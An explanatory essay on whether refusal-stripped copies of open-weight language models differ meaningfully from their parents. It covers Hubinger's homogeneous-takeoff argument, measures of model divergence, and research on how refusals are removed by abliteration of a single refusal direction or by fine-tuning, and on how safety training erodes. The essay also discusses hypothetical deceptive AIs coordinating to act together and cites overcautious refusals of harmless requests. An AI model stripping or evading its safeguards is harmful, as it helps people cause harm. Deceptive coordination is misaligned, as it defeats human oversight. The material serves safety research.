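# Refusal-stripped and uncensored AI models as evidence that models from one parent can truly differ

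## Models derived from a common parent, and the claim that they add little diversity

A language model is a program that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict what comes next. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, copy it and change its weights. People have made thousands of modified models this way, mostly from those published by a few developers. A common view is that these modified models add little real diversity and are just a handful of models under many names.

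Copies of a released model with the refusals removed look like a counterexample to the claim that models from a common parent add little diversity. Such a copy inherits almost everything it knows from the released model, yet it will normally help with a poisoning when the released model would normally decline.

### Training, refusals and their removal

Developers make a modern language model in two stages. In pretraining, they start from random weights and run an enormous body of text through the model, adjusting the weights a little each time to make the word that actually came next more probable. The pretrained model has absorbed a lot of information and continues text well, but it does not behave like an assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. In post-training, developers train the model to answer by showing it examples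 of good responses. They also have it write responses and reinforce the ones that score well with human raters, other models or automatic checks.

Models mostly learn to refuse during post-training, when developers teach them to decline requests about weapons, crime, abuse and so on, usually with a sentence or two of explanation. Some companies also run separate filters around their models, but the refusals themselves come from the same weights that store French grammar and organic chemistry. Someone who has the weights can therefore remove the refusals, but can't assume in advance that this will leave the rest of the model unchanged.

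Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights instead of random ones, usually on far fewer examples. Post-training is itself a fine-tuning of the pretrained model. The parent model is the released, post-trained model that someone copies and modifies. Many papers call it the "base model", but others use that phrase for the pretrained model, which responds quite differently to harmful requests. A derivative is any model made by changing a parent's weights. If θ stands for the parent's weights, the derivative's weights are θ + Δ. The crudest argument that derivatives add little diversity is that Δ is small, but whether it is small depends on what it is compared with and how it is measured.

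Three kinds of derivative are relevant here. In abliteration, someone edits the weights directly, without further training, to disable the internal signal that refusal depends on. An uncensored fine-tune is trained further on examples that contain no refusals until it largely stops refusing. Adversarial fine-tuning aims to make the model comply with harmful requests in particular, or get better at harmful tasks. Safety researchers also do this to find out how dangerous a published model could become if someone modified it maliciously. A "refusal-stripped model" is the product of any of these methods, provided that it no longer refuses.

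Abliteration gives the cleanest comparison for studying how refusals affected a model's behavior, because it adds no new training text. An uncensored fine-tune also picks up the tone, opinions and mistakes of its training examples, so if it is ruder than its parent or worse at arithmetic, the missing refusals may not be the cause. Adversarial fine-tuning may also teach the model new skills.

### Hubinger's case for sameness

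People worried about the field's convergence before most of these derivatives existed. Bommasani and colleagues defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" that people can then adapt to many different tasks, and they called the wider trend homogenization. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), which quotes their definition, uses the term "unification" instead and dates the first wave to around 2015, when deep learning pushed other methods to the edge of machine learning research.

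Evan Hubinger made a much stronger claim in 2020, when he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's newsletter described it as an argument that the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, will probably closely resemble one another. Hubinger was writing about "takeoff", the period after people first build really powerful AI, and he cared most about resemblance in alignment, meaning whether a system is trying to do what people want. In a homogeneous takeoff, the deployed systems are either all aligned to about the same degree or all misaligned to about the same degree.

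Hubinger's reasons are mostly economic. Training a leading system costs vastly more than running it, so he expected an organization that had trained one to run many copies and fine-tune it for new jobs. Most other organizations would buy or license a copy. A few would insist on their own, such as a government that does not trust a rival's AI, but a training run would be so expensive, perhaps one percent of a country's GDP, that they would reuse a proven architecture rather than try a new one. He thought secrecy would not prevent copying, because a company can guard its weights, but departing employees can take the general idea behind its method with them. Later systems would resemble earlier ones because developers would use the earlier ones to build them. Smaller and more reckless groups would eventually enter the field, but by then the frontier would be well past anything they could make.

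All of this supports common descent, or at least common method. Hubinger needed a further claim, about fine-tuning, to conclude that the models would also share their alignment, and refusal-stripped models bear more directly on that claim than on anything else he wrote. He said that some fine-tuning is part of building a general system, and he expected developers everywhere to do that part in much the same way. Once the system is general enough for every task that anyone wants from it, he argued, further fine-tuning only points it at one of those tasks, as a clever prompt would. He called this task location. Pointing the system at a new task would not change whether it is really trying to do whatever task people give it or is pursuing something else underneath.

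Hubinger meant the claim to apply to a "mesa-optimizer", a term he and his co-authors had introduced the year before for a system that searches for ways to achieve a fairly coherent goal of its own. When a critic asked whether the argument already held for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, he answered that he was quite unsure and that being a mesa-optimizer was about the right test. This makes the argument hard to check against existing models, because a defender can always reply that a derivative whose character changed under fine-tuning was not yet the kind of system Hubinger meant.

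He argued that AIs with the same structure, or even the same weights, should find it easy to cooperate, which makes catastrophes that start with AIs failing to strike a bargain less likely. A homogeneous world would also avoid the negotiation he feared most, between humans and an aligned AI on one side and a misaligned AI on the other. But the same ease of cooperation would help systems that are all deceptive in the same way. They could wait and act together, and people would not get the early, clumsy failure by a single system that might have warned them. He therefore concluded that the first advanced system has to be right, even if progress is gradual and many organizations take part.

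A later argument from statistics props up one piece of this, the idea that the same recipe yields the same result. For a model that predicts numbers, the expected squared error splits into three terms:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance is how much individual models' predictions scatter around their average when the models are trained on different samples of data or from different random starts. In experiments and idealized settings with very large neural networks, variance tends to rise, peak and then fall as models get bigger, so big models trained separately come to agree more. This differs from textbook statistics, in which variance grows with model size. Nobody has defined "equally aligned" precisely enough to say how much scatter two equally aligned systems could have. The finding also concerns models trained toward the same goal, so it can't be used to predict what happens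 when someone takes a copy and deliberately trains it toward the opposite behavior.

### Homogeneous in what?

Hubinger's critics largely accepted that methods would converge. One expected the same algorithms everywhere but very different fine-tuning data, and thought that alignment depends a good deal on the data. GPT-3's users were already fine-tuning it in different ways for different jobs. If so, the economic reasons support homogeneity in algorithms, but homogeneity in alignment still needs an argument. The critic advised that anyone calling a group of systems homogeneous should say in what respect.

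The advice is good, and *Should attention be all we need?* includes an example that shows why. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a transformer, the same architecture that nearly all chatbots use. But its developers trained it only for that task, and it is no use for conversation. The shared architecture here is almost no evidence that the models behave alike.

That same critic did expect deployed systems to end up about equally aligned, because people would work at aligning all of them. But the makers of refusal-stripped models work at the opposite. Another commentator raised this problem by asking whether Hubinger thought it impossible to fine-tune an aligned system into a misaligned one, or only thought that everyone who fine-tuned these systems would be careful. The first is a claim about neural networks that only experiments can settle. One careless or contrary person with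 the weights is enough to make an exception to the second. The commentator suspected that people would share learning algorithms and still end up with different models, because fine-tuning could go far enough to produce more or less a new one.

Hubinger considered a related objection, that a rival might copy the leading system but leave out the alignment. He doubted that the alignment could be separated so neatly from the rest of the system, or that anyone would want to separate it, since everyone wants their AI to do what they ask.

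Refusals challenge both answers. Removing them is an attempt at this kind of separation, and people can measure how cleanly it works. As for motive, people who remove refusals generally do it because they think the refusing model fails to do what they ask. The altered copy is arguably better aligned if alignment means trying to do what the user wants, but plainly worse if it means not helping anyone to do harm. So a defender of Hubinger can say that he was never talking about refusals, and that a model's underlying goals could be the same before and after their removal. That may be right, but it would also mean that two models can be homogeneous in Hubinger's sense even if only one of them explains how to poison someone.

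In a further exchange, one commentator expected competing AIs to converge as fighter aircraft had. Nearly all fighters in the First World War were slow, cloth-covered biplanes, and nearly all in the Second were metal monoplanes. The Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero had different strengths but similar designs. Someone else replied that the result depends on what is compared, because vehicles in general vary more than fighter planes do. The example can also be taken to show that similar designs can serve opposing sides, as the Spitfire and the Messerschmitt did.

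The conclusions about coordination also met resistance. Humans are built very much alike and still go to war. Even exact copies of one system could come into conflict if each wants resources for itself, because "for myself" means something different for each copy. According to a more detailed reply, similar systems could verify each other's promises more easily and might share a sense of what a fair deal is, but verification also makes threats more credible, and the shared sense of fairness may not last if each system's owner tunes it to represent that owner in negotiations. Hubinger thought such conflicts, between people who each have an AI assistant, would be less dangerous than a conflict with a misaligned AI. On either view, much depends on how far later tuning can change a system.

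### Failures that happen together

Sameness worries people for a plainer reason, which needs no theory of takeoff. Engineers who build systems out of many computers assume that some will fail, and they add spares. Spares help to the extent that they do not fail at the same moment. Suppose two AI systems each fail on a given kind of case with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. Then

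P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If two systems each fail in 5 percent of cases and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail in 0.25 percent of cases. At a correlation of one half, both fail in about 2.6 percent. At full correlation, both fail in 5 percent, so the second system adds nothing.

If almost every AI in the economy is a modified version of one of a few models, a flaw in one of those models may turn up in hospitals, banks and ministries at once. One worrying case is an army that has handed much of its work to AI. A fault that led the AI to take part in a coup would be survivable if the army used several systems and only one had the fault. This requires systems with unrelated faults, and it is not obvious that the market will produce them, because training models and testing them on real tasks are both expensive, and people build tools around the models that already lead. Concentration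 also has an advantage, since a few developers are easier to oversee than hundreds.

For this purpose, models are homogeneous if they make the same mistakes. A parent and its refusal-stripped copy may disagree about every request that touches on poison and still give the same wrong answer about a drug interaction. The correlation ρ could therefore be low for refusal errors and close to 1 for factual ones. On refusals, the two models even make opposite errors, since the copy answers requests it should have declined while the parent declines harmless ones that look suspicious.

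### The counterexample, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the case against the claim that derivatives add little diversity is short:

1. Two systems that respond in opposite ways to the same request differ in a way that matters.
2. A parent model and its refusal-stripped copy respond in opposite ways to the same request.
3. So common descent does not guarantee common behavior.

The conclusion is modest because it only denies a guarantee, and one pair of models is enough to refute that. Hubinger was making a forecast about the leading systems, so he could accept all three lines and still call the exceptions unimportant. The conclusion follows from the second line alone. The first line keeps it from being trivial, since a parent and a copy that differ only in the favorite color they name also fail to behave alike.

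Removing a model's refusals does not guarantee that the copy will respond in the opposite way to its parent. The removal may be partial, the parent may already answer some harmful requests, and the copy may agree to help but produce something useless. Researchers therefore test matched pairs, a parent and its derivative under identical conditions, so that only the modification differs. The interesting result is how much their responses differ.

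Most of the disagreement is about whether the difference between a parent and its modified copy matters. Inspecting the models' internals can show how much changed. If the copy still represents a request as harmful, exactly as its parent does, and has lost only the last step from there to declining, it is natural to describe the two as one model with a switch. That description is harder to apply if the modification caused a reorganization that affected everything the model does. Researchers can also compare matched pairs on behavior other than refusals. An off-target effect, a change in behavior that the modification was not meant to cause, suggests that the refusals depended on something broader in the model. Theory offers ways to measure how far apart two models are and how much effort it took to move them apart. Without such measures, whether models "differ in a way that matters" is mostly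 a matter of taste.

Refusals might be a special case, a habit that developers added late and that is easy to remove, while knowledge, skill and general character stay as pretraining and post-training left them. Experiments that train a model further and look for changes in those other properties test how far the conclusion extends beyond refusals. They are also the closest thing available to a direct test of Hubinger's view that later fine-tuning only locates a task. Error statistics address the engineers' worry by showing whether models that behave differently also make different mistakes.

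Counts of published models don't test any of the three lines, but they still matter to the original claim. That claim was about the whole population of derivatives, and a counterexample that hardly anyone runs would leave that population about as uniform as before.

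## Measuring how far two models differ and how much it costs to make them differ

A copy can behave very differently from its parent after very little work, or much the same after a great deal of further training, so the difference in behavior and the effort needed to produce it need separate measures. Much of the argument over whether refusal-stripped models "really" differ from their parents comes from treating a change that took little effort as a small change.

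### Refusals, disagreements and probabilities

The simplest way to measure how far the two models in a matched pair differ is to compare their refusal rates, the share of a set of prompts that each model declines. The result depends heavily on which prompts researchers choose, and it can hide differences. Two models that each refuse 300 of 1,000 prompts have the same refusal rate even if they never refuse the same prompt.

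The disagreement rate avoids this by comparing the models prompt by prompt. For two models f and g and a randomly chosen prompt x,

D(f, g) = P( f(x) ≠ g(x) )

If the only possible outcomes are "refuses" and "complies", the two models above disagree on 600 prompts out of 1,000, so D is 0.6. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives "churn" as another name for this measure and notes that two very accurate models can't disagree much. If each gets 95 percent of answers right, they can differ on at most 10 percent of the questions. A test on which both models score high will therefore make them look alike.

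Comparing accuracy scores can hide how much a copy differs from its parent. If the copy gets 5 percent of questions wrong that its parent got right, and another 5 percent right that its parent got wrong, its accuracy is unchanged even though a tenth of its answers have switched between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes "flips" and distinguishes measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance, such as flips.

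Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities behind the answers. At each step a language model gives every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, some probability. Let p_t and q_t be the parent's and the copy's probabilities at position t in a text of T tokens. Then

KL = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) · log( p_t(v) / q_t(v) )

where v runs over all possible tokens. KL is zero if the two models always give the same probabilities, and it has no upper limit. It can be read as the extra storage per token that someone would need to record the parent's text with a code designed for the copy's probabilities.

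### What averages hide

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the copy differs from its parent on 80 percent of the harmful prompts, and the two agree on everything else. Then

D = 0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.0008

The models disagree on 0.08 percent of all prompts, but they behave in nearly opposite ways on the prompts the modification targeted. A comparison on 1,000 random prompts would have a 45 percent chance of finding no disagreement. By this measure, a copy that differed only in its answers to 5 percent of harmless trivia questions would be about 60 times further from the parent.

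Measurements of real models have the same problem. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL from the probabilities that different models gave to 10,000 passages of general text. For 66 pairs of a model and its fine-tuned copy, the median was 0.40 bits per byte. Storing a model's weights at lower precision, which people do to save memory and not to change behavior, gave a median of 0.44, so a typical fine-tuned copy is about as far from its original as a compressed copy is. Two random models of the same type were 0.95 apart, and two random models of any type were 2.2 apart.

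Their figures also show that small models with 410 million weights, trained separately from different random starts, ended up only about 0.1 apart. These models shared a recipe but no trained weights, yet they were closer to each other than the typical fine-tuned copy was to its parent. That fits Hubinger's idea that the same recipe yields the same result, at least for one small model on ordinary text. But ordinary text contains few requests that a model would refuse, so none of these numbers could show a change in refusals.

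Averaging over the tokens of one answer also hides where in the answer two models differ. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured, token by token, how far safety-trained models had moved from their pretrained versions on harmful answers. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. In a long answer those few tokens barely affect the mean, though they largely determine whether the model refuses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this pattern arises because a pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once one has begun, so training has little to correct at later positions and mostly changes the opening.

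*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) shows what we can and can't infer from KL about changes in a model's decisions. It compares 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies, giving both models the same preceding text and counting how often the most probable next token changes. For small perturbations, this flip rate grows roughly as the square root of KL, because the gap between the two leading tokens shifts in proportion to the size of the perturbation, while KL rises in proportion to its square.

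Reports average KL over tokens before the square root is taken, so two copies with the same reported KL can differ in how many decisions changed. If one copy has a divergence of 0.001 at every token, and another has 0.1 at one token in a hundred and none elsewhere, both average 0.001. By the square-root rule, though, the first has about ten times as many changed decisions. In Felicio's data, the conversion from KL to flips varied fourfold across models and kinds of text. She also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts. When their flip rates differed by at least 10 percent, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 11 percent of cases.

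Total variation made the same mistake in only 1 percent of cases. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ_v | p(v) − q(v) |

In her experiments the flip rate was close to total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, though the ratio fell below one on computer code for two of the models she added later. She studied compression, not the removal of refusals, but total variation is useful for both because it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. If a parent refuses a certain request 99 percent of the time and its copy refuses it 2 percent of the time, the total variation between their complete responses to that request is at least 0.97, out of a maximum of 1.

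None of these measures distinguishes important differences from trivial ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for behavioral differences at the tokens where two models diverged most, and found mostly formatting differences. For example, one model marked headings with hash signs where the other used bold type, and one wrote mathematics between double dollar signs where the other used single ones. To make a useful comparison, researchers therefore have to start by choosing prompts on which a difference would matter, and justify that choice.

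### The shortest program that does the job

The usual argument that modified copies are superficial rests on how little it takes to make them. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. ("Alignment" here means any training that adapts a model to its users, whether or not it concerns safety.) Supporters pointed out that a thousand examples, changes to a few weights, or a well-chosen prompt could turn a pretrained model into a decent assistant. Critics replied that skills keep improving with more fine-tuning. It was hard to tell who was right because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial".

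Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a length. A task T consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. T_δ means reaching an average score of at least δ on it. The complexity of the task is the length in bits of the shortest program P that gets there:

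C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that has to solve 90 percent of school mathematics problems unaided would presumably be enormous, since it must handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program can use a model's weights θ for free, it can be much shorter:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

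I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many tasks with a high C(T_δ), C(T_δ | θ) is small when θ is a pretrained model. Including the score δ in the definition addresses the critics' point, because a task may need very little extra information to reach 70 percent and much more to reach 95.

No procedure can compute these quantities in general, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on C(T_δ | θ), so the researchers searched for short programs. They used three models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion, and three tasks: school mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and instructions with rules that a computer can check, such as using no commas. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, and others contained either a small set of additional weights or compressed examples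 on which the program first trains the model. A program's length included its script and data, but not standard software libraries.

The programs were very short. The pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the mathematics problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, the largest Olmo3 model solved 72.2 percent. With 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph from a standard image collection, it solved 78.4 percent. For translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. Following instructions required longer programs, a little over a megabyte for the models' best performance.

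Post-training shortened the programs by orders of magnitude. The pretrained 7-billion-weight Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million for its best score on instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain. In the extreme case, SmolLM3's mathematics score before post-training kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, so the best result came from replacing every weight. The developers of both models had included training data for these two tasks in post-training, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, the result changes the hypothesis a little, because pretraining made high scores reachable but post-training accounted for much of the reduction in the program length needed to reach them.

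The starting point therefore matters for a derivative. Someone who modifies a released parent starts after the expensive training that gave it both its abilities and its tendency to answer questions.

### How small an edit can be

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the same measure for unsafe tasks when a developer publishes a model's weights. They did not measure refusals, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that a single list of 4,096 numbers, a vector, is enough to specify the change from parent to copy, as the work on a "refusal direction" suggests for some models. At 16 bits each, the numbers take up

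4,096 × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes

A parent with 8 billion weights at the same precision takes up 16 gigabytes, about two million times the size of the vector. The vector is about a twentieth of the 151 kilobytes above.

A short rule can spread the effect of one vector over billions of weights, so this edit might look large to someone who counted the changed weights and tiny to someone who counted the bits needed to describe it. The second count bounds the cost, through a simple inequality. Anyone who has the parent can make the copy by applying the edit, and can then do with it whatever the copy can do. So for any task,

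C(T_δ | parent) ≤ len(edit) + C(T_δ | copy) + constant

where the constant covers the few lines of code that apply the edit. Let the task be to comply with requests that the parent refuses. The copy does this with almost no program at all, so the parent is at most about 8 kilobytes away from doing it. A shorter edit may exist, which is why this is only an upper bound.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the length of the finished program, so the bound doesn't cover the effort of finding the edit, and even a short program can be hard to find. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give an example from harmless school mathematics. They trained 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes, and raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 76 to 91 percent on problems of the kind it was trained on. To find those 26 bytes, they had the model attempt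 7,500 problems four times each in three rounds, for a total of 90,000 attempts, and they repeated the training with different settings to see which worked best.

The training method also mattered. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's own correct solutions. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83 percent, and this method needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do equally well. They attribute the difference to how much the model has to absorb. A worked solution contains a lot of detail that is irrelevant to getting the answer right, while a mark of right or wrong carries one bit. The size of an edit therefore depends partly on the method used to find it, so a large edit doesn't prove that the change in behavior required one.

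### Does cheap mean shallow?

A change that fits into 8 kilobytes is shallow in one sense but not in another.

Suppose a bank's payment software blocks any transfer that fails a security check. If a programmer deletes the word "not" from one line, the software will approve the transfers it used to block and block the ones it used to approve. This edit of a few bytes makes the two versions behave very differently, but the programmer has not written a new payment system. The edit can be so short because the software already contains everything needed to approve a transfer.

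In general, an n-bit edit can select one of at most 2ⁿ copies of a model. This limits how many different copies such edits can produce, but not how much each copy can differ from the parent. For example, a single bit can select between two copies that behave in opposite ways.

A short edit does limit how much the copy can have learned. Rearranged, the inequality above becomes

C(T_δ | copy) ≥ C(T_δ | parent) − len(edit) − constant

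If giving the parent a skill would take 10 million bits, an edit of 65,536 bits (8 kilobytes) can reduce the number still needed by at most 65,536. This limit matters for broad skills but much less for single facts, since 8 kilobytes of plain text is about 1,400 words, enough for quite a few facts that the parent lacked. But a vector that someone found by looking for refusals is unlikely to contain any of those facts.

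If a short edit makes a model helpful with a wide range of harmful requests, most of that ability must already have been in the parent. Qi and colleagues have direct evidence of this for two older models. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained and safety-trained versions of each and had another model judge the answers. Pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, and its safety-trained version to none. For Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4 and 2.1 percent. Post-training had suppressed behavior that the pretrained models already showed, so removing refusals restores it. Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers probably worked in a similar way, since the paper cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model can already do and adds that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. In another evaluation setup, the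 model scored 88.2 percent without the 13 numbers, and they added less than four points, though they raised its score on one set of harder competition problems from 30 to 54.5 percent.

Likewise, a change to a model can take a lot of work and still be shallow. Reordering the units inside a neural network, together with their connections, can change a vast number of weights without changing any output. Ordinary training has a similar effect. Kishino and colleagues followed models late in pretraining and found that their weights kept drifting at a steady rate while their predictions hardly changed.

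The inequality supports the claim that a refusal-stripped copy adds no knowledge, so someone who thinks derivatives add little diversity can still make that claim. But the counterexample was about how the models respond to a request, and the length of the edit is not evidence about that.

### Why models drift back towards pretraining

If post-training covers up behavior that remains in the model, further training might uncover it even when nobody intends that. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to do this because of the quantity of data.

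Their theory treats a language model as a compressor. Text that a model predicts well can be stored in few bits, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together with a limited number of weights. Let D₁ be the large pretraining dataset, D₂ the small one used for alignment, and suppose someone adds a much smaller dataset D₃. The model now compresses both earlier datasets slightly worse. Under the theory's assumptions, compression of the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, where

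k = |D₁| / |D₂|

Olmo3's developers used 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, which makes k about 130. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs in series, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same force stretches the weaker spring much further. They also compare the datasets to a large city and a village that share a budget, where a planner who wants the most output for the region will cut the village's funding first.

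The theory simplifies heavily by describing a model that compresses all three datasets jointly. Developers train on the datasets one after another, and recent data can have a large influence just because they came later. Ji and colleagues say the main theoretical weakness is their assumption about how the data are distributed.

They call the overall tendency elasticity and tested it in two parts. One part, "resistance", is a model's tendency to keep its original behavior. They fine-tuned three Llama models, saved versions along the way, and then trained earlier versions on the responses of later ones and later versions on the responses of earlier ones. Training a later version on an earlier one's responses gave a lower training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were considerable (0.167 against 0.235) and some were negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).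 The comparison is not quite fair, because the two directions use different target texts, and an earlier version's responses may be easier to predict.

"Rebound" means that the further training has moved a model from its original behavior, the faster later training moves it back. Ji and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of safe conversation and then on a little unsafe conversation. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behavior. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't limited to safety. It was stronger in larger models of the Qwen family, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in versions of another model that had more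 pretraining.

A fall in safety after training on unsafe examples is weak evidence of a pull from pretraining, since the examples themselves also make the model less safe. To separate the two effects, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, used ordinary instruction data, unrelated to safety, in the second stage. Safety still declined, and it did so faster when the earlier safety training had been narrow, with the same template for every refusal, than when it had been varied. Models that they had trained into broadly harmful behavior also rebounded, returning to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data. If harmful behavior is as unstable as safe behavior, models drift back towards their earlier behavior rather than specifically towards harm.

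Huang and colleagues also gave models different amounts of safety training, reversed it until all of them scored about the same as the model without safety training, and then began the safety training again. The models that had received more safety training relearned it faster. Two models can therefore behave alike on a test and still differ in how much training it takes to change them. The researchers point out that elasticity does not explain this lasting effect of the earlier training. Their theory covers only fine-tuning on limited sets of examples, so it may not apply to the much larger post-training of commercial models.

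Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, put more of the blame on how developers teach refusals. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful prompts began with the same few words, while the most common opening for harmless prompts appeared in about 1 percent of answers. A model learned to give a fixed refusal to harmful prompts about as quickly as it learned to answer them all with an arbitrary, unrelated sentence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stock refusals have little connection to the meaning of the request, and that this is why later training easily overwrites them.

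They then trained pretrained models on safe responses that explained what was wrong with each request, and followed this with harmless fine-tuning. These models gave harmful answers to 59, 70 and 61 percent of test prompts in three set-ups, against 75, 87 and 80 percent for models that had learned a fixed refusal. The refusals that explained the problem lasted longer, though most of the answers were still harmful by the end. The quantity of data may well explain much of what remains. But the developer of a parent model seems to have some control over how easily its refusals wear off, and refusals may be easy to remove from today's models partly because of how developers wrote them.

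## What changes inside a model that no longer refuses

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their training experiments that stock refusals have little connection to the meaning of a request. Anyone who has a model's weights can also look for that connection directly, by recording the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt.

### Activations and directions

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They depend on the prompt, while the weights stay the same. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, often about 4,000 of them. Each of its several dozen layers takes the list as input and adds its output to it. The model uses the final list to compute the probabilities for the next token.

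A list of two numbers is a point on a flat map, and a list of 4,000 is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space, and the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the property is present. Researchers have found directions for properties including sentiment, humor and truth, and for broader character traits.

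Suppose a model had only two activations, and the second tracked whether the model was about to refuse. A harmful request produces the activations (3, 4). Setting the second activation to zero turns this into (3, 0). The first activation hasn't changed, so neither has anything that depends only on it. But a harmless request that used to produce (3, −1) now also produces (3, 0), so the later layers can no longer distinguish the two requests.

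Directions in real models are not always at right angles. If another property lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), its strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 before the removal and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 afterwards. Researchers measure this overlap by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is 0.8. Removing a direction leaves another property nearly unchanged only if the cosine is close to zero.

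### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refused far fewer when the researchers erased the direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, with the explanation that the information could be dangerous.

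Erasing the direction shows that refusal depends on it, and adding the direction shows that it is enough to cause a refusal. The researchers also proved that a permanent change to the weights can have exactly the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs. The finding therefore applies to abliterated copies, and it is why a few kilobytes can describe such an edit.

Later work has confirmed both effects. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Removing the refusal direction raised the share of harmful requests the models did not refuse from between 9 and 35 percent to at least 98.6 percent. Adding it made them refuse 94.5 to 99.8 percent of harmless requests.

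Erasing the refusal direction worked better in some models than in others. On a separate test of 159 harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues found that three edited Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 percent. Three edited Llama-2 models complied with 61 to 80 percent without the developer's default instructions, but with only 4 to 23 percent when those instructions came before the request. Something besides the erased direction could evidently still make the Llama-2 models decline.

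### More than one direction

Showing that one direction controls refusal doesn't show that it is the only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. The regions it found are cones, which contain every combination

r = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₖrₖ, with each λᵢ ≥ 0

of k perpendicular directions. It found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The original single direction may therefore be one of many that would have worked.

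"Refusal" also covers several kinds of behavior. A model may decline because a request is dangerous, because it can't do what the user wants, or because the user left out something essential. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

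Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Each one made the Gemma model refuse at least 92 percent of the prompts that called for refusal and at least 93 percent of the harmless prompts. The refusals differed in wording. One direction produced remarks about not being human, another produced brief expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgments or warnings about the law. The researchers then broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small set shared by all the categories, along with many specific to one or a few.

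Erasing the direction for safety refusals left the models still declining roughly 30 to 50 percent of prompts in categories unrelated to safety. Erasing what all the categories had in common stopped 70 to 87 percent of refusals, depending on the model. A model described as no longer refusing has usually stopped refusing only on safety grounds, so it may help with a poisoning but still decline another request because it has no body, or ask for a missing detail.

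### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model could stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the distinction no longer affects its answer. In the first case, the copy would have lost understanding and might misjudge danger in other situations too. The second case fits the description of parent and copy as one model, with refusal switched on in one and off in the other.

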